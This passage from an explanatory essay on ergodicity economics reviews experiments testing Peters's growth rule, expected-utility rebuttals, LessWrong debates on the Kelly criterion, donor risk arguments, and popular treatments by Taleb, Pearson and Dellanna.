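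That enormous number compares the growth rule with only one rival, which allows no change at all, so it provides little evidence for or against other explanations for a change. The individual estimates are less independent than they look, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the group average. The group intervals are a better guide to how precisely the experiment measured η. They fit the growth rule well, but would also fit a multiplicative value of 0.7 or 1.4.

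Personal differences persisted, as people who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Skjold and colleagues conclude that the dynamics were the main influence in this artificial setting, but that a complete theory also needs personal traits. This conclusion is closer to the economists' position than some of Peters's earlier statements are.

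### Time pressure in Brussels

*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with economics students in Brussels. The analysis covers 81 of them. Each student made 80 choices between two bets, with the outcomes shown as numbers. Except in a few easy checks, the bets had the same expected value, but one was riskier. Their growth rates were equal under additive dynamics, but the safer bet grew faster under multiplicative dynamics. Some students saw a clock counting up beside the bets, though it had no effect on the game. The six students with the most capital at the end won cash prizes.

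The clock made no detectable difference under additive dynamics. Under multiplicative dynamics, students with the clock chose the safer bet more often than those without it (P = 7 × 10⁻⁵). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues infer that intuition favours long-run growth. But they compared students with and without the clock rather than choices under additive and multiplicative dynamics, so the result is only indirect evidence for the growth rule. The prizes also rewarded finishing near the top, which can make risky bets attractive even to normally cautious people.

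The three experiments are not independent of the programme. Peters is an author of the 2026 study, and all five of its authors signed the reply to Ford and Kay. Oliver Hulme, an author of the 2021 study, and two authors of the Brussels study also signed it. Skjold and colleagues mention a separate experiment by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, in which people staked about 15% of their wealth on average when the growth-optimal stake was 20%. But individual stakes varied widely, and the experiment had no additive condition for comparison.

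### Could a stable utility function produce the same results?

The Copenhagen results count strongly against one model, in which a person applies the same isoelastic function to current wealth in every choice, as if no other rounds mattered. Skjold and colleagues say that this is one interpretation of expected utility theory. Doctor and colleagues argue that it is the wrong one, because participants keep only their final wealth and should judge each choice by its effect on that wealth.

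A fixed utility function over final wealth can produce a similar change. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 1,000 points and expects to have about 10,000 after the other rounds. In the additive session, a gain or loss of 300 points is small next to 10,000, so the person treats it almost linearly. An experimenter who compares the choice with the current 1,000 points would estimate η at about 0.1. In the multiplicative session, the logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each round, so each factor counts the same whatever happens in the other rounds, and the estimate is η = 1. Skjold and colleagues found nearly these values.

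The explanation works only if people expect to finish with about ten times their current wealth. That is implausible for the 2021 experiment, where only ten outcomes counted. By direct calculation, a participant who always chose the gamble with the higher average would gain only about 550 kroner on the initial 1,000. Logarithmic utility over final wealth would then give an additive η of at least about 0.65, far above the estimated 0.15. In the 2026 experiment all 160 choices counted, so participants could reasonably expect larger gains, although the experimenters limited how far wealth could rise or fall.

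The two accounts also make different predictions about the end of the additive session. The growth rule predicts η = 0 up to the last choice, while logarithmic utility over final wealth predicts that η rises towards 1 as fewer rounds remain. Skjold and colleagues found a difference between the additive and multiplicative sessions in both the first and the second half of the choices, which is some evidence against the final-wealth account. A sharper test would be to tell participants how many rounds remain and examine their last few choices.

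## What have rationalist and risk-focused readers taken from the notes?

Peters's ideas also have readers outside economics. Some write on LessWrong, a forum about probability, decision theory and good reasoning whose members often call themselves rationalists. Others are essayists and investors who worry mainly about ruin. Only some cite the lecture notes. The rest work from Peters's papers or Nassim Taleb's essays, so it is hard to tell how widely the notes themselves are read.

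### A Seattle meetup reads Peters

*Meetup Notes*, a LessWrong post, describes about five hours that a handful of people in Seattle spent on Peters's claims, partly because Taleb was so enthusiastic about ergodicity. They worked through the coin toss and agreed that almost all the winnings come from a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. They were less impressed by arguments about repeating the bet endlessly, since a player who can stop after any round doesn't have to commit to a thousand rounds.

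They also asked whether a rich casino could bankrupt a player who cares only about expected wealth by offering nothing but favourable bets. They sketched a proof that a casino with finite money cannot push the chance of bankruptcy arbitrarily close to 100%. A short calculation supports this, because favourable bets never lower the player's expected wealth and the player can never hold more than the two sides' combined money. If the player starts with $100 and the casino with $9,900, the player has at least a 1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy, which still allows a 99% chance of going broke.

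The group then read Peters's paper on the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about why few people would pay much for a lottery ticket whose expected payout is infinite. They suspected the argument was circular, because maximising the exponential growth rate of wealth already means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The complaint is fair for multiplicative dynamics, where the notes adopt the growth rule as an axiom, but under other dynamics the rule doesn't lead to the logarithm.

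In a comment on *Meetup Notes*, Issa Rice gave the example of a player with $30 who wins $15 on heads and loses $11 on tails, with the same sums in every round. Wealth grows by $2 a round on average, so a player following the growth rule accepts the bet. Someone with logarithmic utility who judges each toss by itself refuses, because the average of ln 45 and ln 19 is less than ln 30. If debt is allowed, the player who accepts almost always becomes rich, while the one who refuses stays at $30 forever.

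If negative wealth ends the game, three tails in a row are enough to ruin the player, so Rice put the risk at one in eight or more. Direct calculation gives about 43%. Rice argued that the survivors would still outcompete cautious players, and took Peters to mean that the growth rule adapts to the game people are in. This describes well what the rule adds to logarithmic utility, but the growth rate of $2 a round does not reflect the 43% risk of ruin.

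### Demski's frequentist reading

Abram Demski, a researcher in decision theory, left two long comments on *Meetup Notes*. He granted that the player in the coin toss almost surely loses, but pointed out that planning further ahead makes no difference to someone who maximises expected money. If the best single bet multiplies expected wealth by C, the best plan for two rounds is to take that bet twice, which multiplies it by C², and the same pattern holds for more rounds.

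The usual derivation of the Kelly criterion gives a different answer because it assumes that wins and losses occur in their expected proportions. This assumption excludes the very lucky histories, which account for most of the expected value. Demski did not think a long horizon justifies excluding them.

Demski then looked for a rule that would keep Peters's idea but differ from logarithmic utility. He suggested maximising the median outcome, but rejected this because a person who follows that rule is indifferent between a certain $100 and a gamble with a 60% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of death. Repeating the gamble helps, since only 36% of people survive two rounds and the median outcome becomes death, but someone may face the choice only once. He found an evolutionary argument like the one Peters and Adamou make more persuasive, but noted that it is compatible with expected utility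 theory.

In the second comment he called Peters's project "frequentist decision theory". Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so averaging over everything that might be true is natural for them. Frequentists treat it as the proportion of times something happens in a long series of trials, which is close to a time average.

The comparison also accounts for two difficulties. The first is that the long-run average may not exist, either for frequentists or for Peters. Demski sent readers to page 24 and section 2.7 of the lecture notes, where Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth that does have a long-run average. The second is that a frequentist has to choose the series of trials to which an event belongs, and Peters has to choose the repeated game to which a decision belongs. Demski thought Peters could say little more about this choice than frequentists do. On this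 reading, the theory explains how to act in a known environment, but people must first work out which environment they are in.

Another commenter replied that the problems disappear if one solves the actual multi-step decision, which the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to do some 70 years ago. Demski liked this reply and continued to favor expected utility, but he found it "viscerally wrong" that a person with linear utility would keep staking everything.

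Rice later wrote a study guide, *Ergodicity*, on a machine-learning wiki. It lists what to read and in what order, and Rice estimates that this took two days. Readers start with two blog posts and the coin toss, and work out that a player needs about 56% heads to break even. They then read sections 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1 to 2.5 of the notes, followed by the St Petersburg paper, some programming exercises and the LessWrong discussion. The list leaves out section 2.7, which Demski had recommended on how to choose the function of wealth. One exercise asks whether someone with logarithmic utility would ever accept an additive gamble with negative growth. Rice thought not, and Jensen's inequality confirms it.

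### Is the Kelly criterion only logarithmic utility?

The argument resumed in 2021, when SimonM wrote in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that people pay too much attention to utility functions and too little to repetition. The post used Peters's coin toss as an example and cited Peters and Adamou for the view that utility functions and repeated bets are two descriptions of the same thing.

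In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), Demski replied that nearly every argument for the Kelly criterion either fails or assumes logarithmic utility without saying so. His example was a bet on a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. A player who stakes half their money each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so someone who starts with $100 still has $100 after 50 heads in 100 flips. But 51 heads give $400 and 49 give $25, which average $212.50. The proportion of heads converges to a half, but small departures from it still make large differences in money, and someone who cares about the average has no reason to ignore them.

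Demski found Peters's argument more sophisticated than the rest but "very ad-hoc". He objected that Peters chooses a quantity that has a time average and then says to maximise it, and that Peters also chooses how to turn a single decision into a repeated game. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because once the dynamics are fixed, so is the stationarity transformation, apart from its scale and starting point. The second is harder to answer.

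The post *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* recommends expected value for one-off choices and the growth rule for multiplicative ones. Matt Ford, an economics researcher, objected in a comment that any finite series of multiplicative bets can be rewritten as a single bet. Two rounds of the coin toss, for example, amount to one bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. Someone following the post's advice would accept this as a single bet, because it raises expected wealth by about 10%, but refuse it if it were described as two rounds.

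SimonM replied to Demski that few people know their own utility function, so they need rules of thumb, and thinking about repetition gives them one. Their views ended up fairly close. Demski still considered the Kelly criterion a decent rule of thumb because most people seem to value money roughly logarithmically.

### Why a donor might stake more than Kelly

For some people the value of money may be closer to linear. *On Kelly and altruism*, another LessWrong post, quotes a thread by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He imagines a bet that will almost certainly lose but has an expected payout of about 1,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion suggests staking $10,000, but he would stake more like $50,000 because he would give the winnings away. He argues that the world's problems are so large that the last dollar would do nearly as much good as the first. By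 his figures, preventing malaria deaths alone could absorb $2 billion a year.

A version of this argument holds up better for a donor who supplies a small part of a cause's funding. Suppose a cause has $1 billion from 1,000 donors with $1 million each, and the good it does depends on the logarithm of the total. One donor is offered a double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll, which here is the cause's $1 billion, so the ideal stake would be $200 million and the donor should bet the whole $1 million. If all 1,000 donors do the same on separate coins, the cause ends up with about $1.2 billion, give or take $30 million. Expected value is then the right guide for the cause, as it is for an investor with a share in many independent coin tosses.

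If the donors all bet on the same coin, the cause has a 40% chance of losing everything. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Christiano (2013) makes this objection about ordinary investments. When one donor's shares fall by 10%, other donors' shares tend to fall too, so being a small donor is no reason to take more risk. The right amount of risk depends on how quickly the value of extra money declines for the cause as a whole. Brian Tomasik adds that a young charity with only a few funders needs a steady income, while one with many potential funders can rely on some of them doing well.

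These arguments belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and Christiano's is older than the 2017 notes. They show that the right stake depends on whose wealth counts. Sarah Constantin writes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried and his cofounders went much further and were willing to accept an endless series of double-or-nothing bets. The argument about small donors does not support this, since a donor who keeps doubling soon stops being small. *Local memes against geometric rationality* notes that the long-run case for Kelly is hard to make to people who expect only a few more rounds.

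### Taleb and Russian roulette

Taleb's essay "The Logic of Risk Taking" begins with a casino example. If a hundred people each gamble for a day and the 28th goes bust, the 29th is unaffected, but one person who gambles for a hundred days and goes bust on day 28 can't keep playing. Taleb credits a paper by Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, not the lecture notes, with showing him how deep the problem is. The casino example has since appeared in at least one investment column, The Currency's *To reach your investing potential do these four things*.

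He makes the same point with Russian roulette for a prize of $1 million. If 600 people each play once, about 500 survive, and the average prize across all 600 is about $833,000. One person who plays ten times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, has a 16% chance of surviving, or (5/6)^10, and after 20 rounds the chance is below 3%. The survival rate of a crowd that plays once is therefore a poor guide for someone who will keep playing.

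*Ergodicity*, a reader's page of online notes, quotes Taleb's conclusion that where ruin is possible, "cost-benefit analyses are no longer possible". But such an analysis can still be done. If the player's heirs keep the prizes, the expected winnings over ten rounds are about $4.2 million. Most people would refuse to play because they value their lives at far more than that, and expected utility theory can represent this preference even for a single round.

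In the same passage, Taleb calls a situation non-ergodic when it contains a barrier from which nobody returns, but the notes define the word differently. The growth rule bans only the risk of total loss under multiplicative dynamics, while Taleb extends the ban to death and other irreversible harm, which the notes' model of wealth doesn't cover.

Applied literally, such a ban would rule out most of ordinary life. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 50 years has about a 1.8% chance of dying from it. Taleb is right that small risks accumulate, and this total is large enough to matter, but many people would accept it for something they do daily. Repeating a risk also doesn't always make ruin certain. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that, the chance that it ever happens is about 2%.

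### Pearson's and Dellanna's advice

Taylor Pearson, who writes about investing and business, retells the casino story in an online guide and compares the gambler's certain ruin to Russian roulette. He says six rounds of Russian roulette guarantee a loss, but that is true only if nobody spins the cylinder between shots. With a fresh spin each time, about a third of players survive six rounds. In a July 2020 newsletter, Pearson credits Peters and the London Mathematical Laboratory and repeats the notes' argument for pooling, using two farmers who cooperate to explain why investors should combine different strategies.

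Pearson also uses Bankman-Fried to teach bet sizing. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it, and asked whether he would keep playing. He was willing, provided the new Earths didn't interact. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any remain is one in 840. Pearson thinks many investors make a similar mistake. They can correct it by betting less. Under the Kelly criterion, an investor facing these odds would stake 2% of their wealth. This advice follows from the growth rule and doesn't require anyone to put avoiding ruin above everything else.

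Luca Dellanna, a consultant, makes survival the theme of his 2020 book *Ergodicity*. He tells of a cousin, a gifted ski racer whose injuries ended his career, and advises readers to put survival ahead of performance. An invented example shows that caution helps only up to a point. A skier who in each race has a 20% chance of winning and a 20% chance of a season-ending injury can expect about 0.9 wins in a ten-race season. A more careful skier, with a 15% chance of winning and a 5% chance of injury, can expect 1.2. But one who never gets hurt and wins only 5% of the time can expect 0.5.
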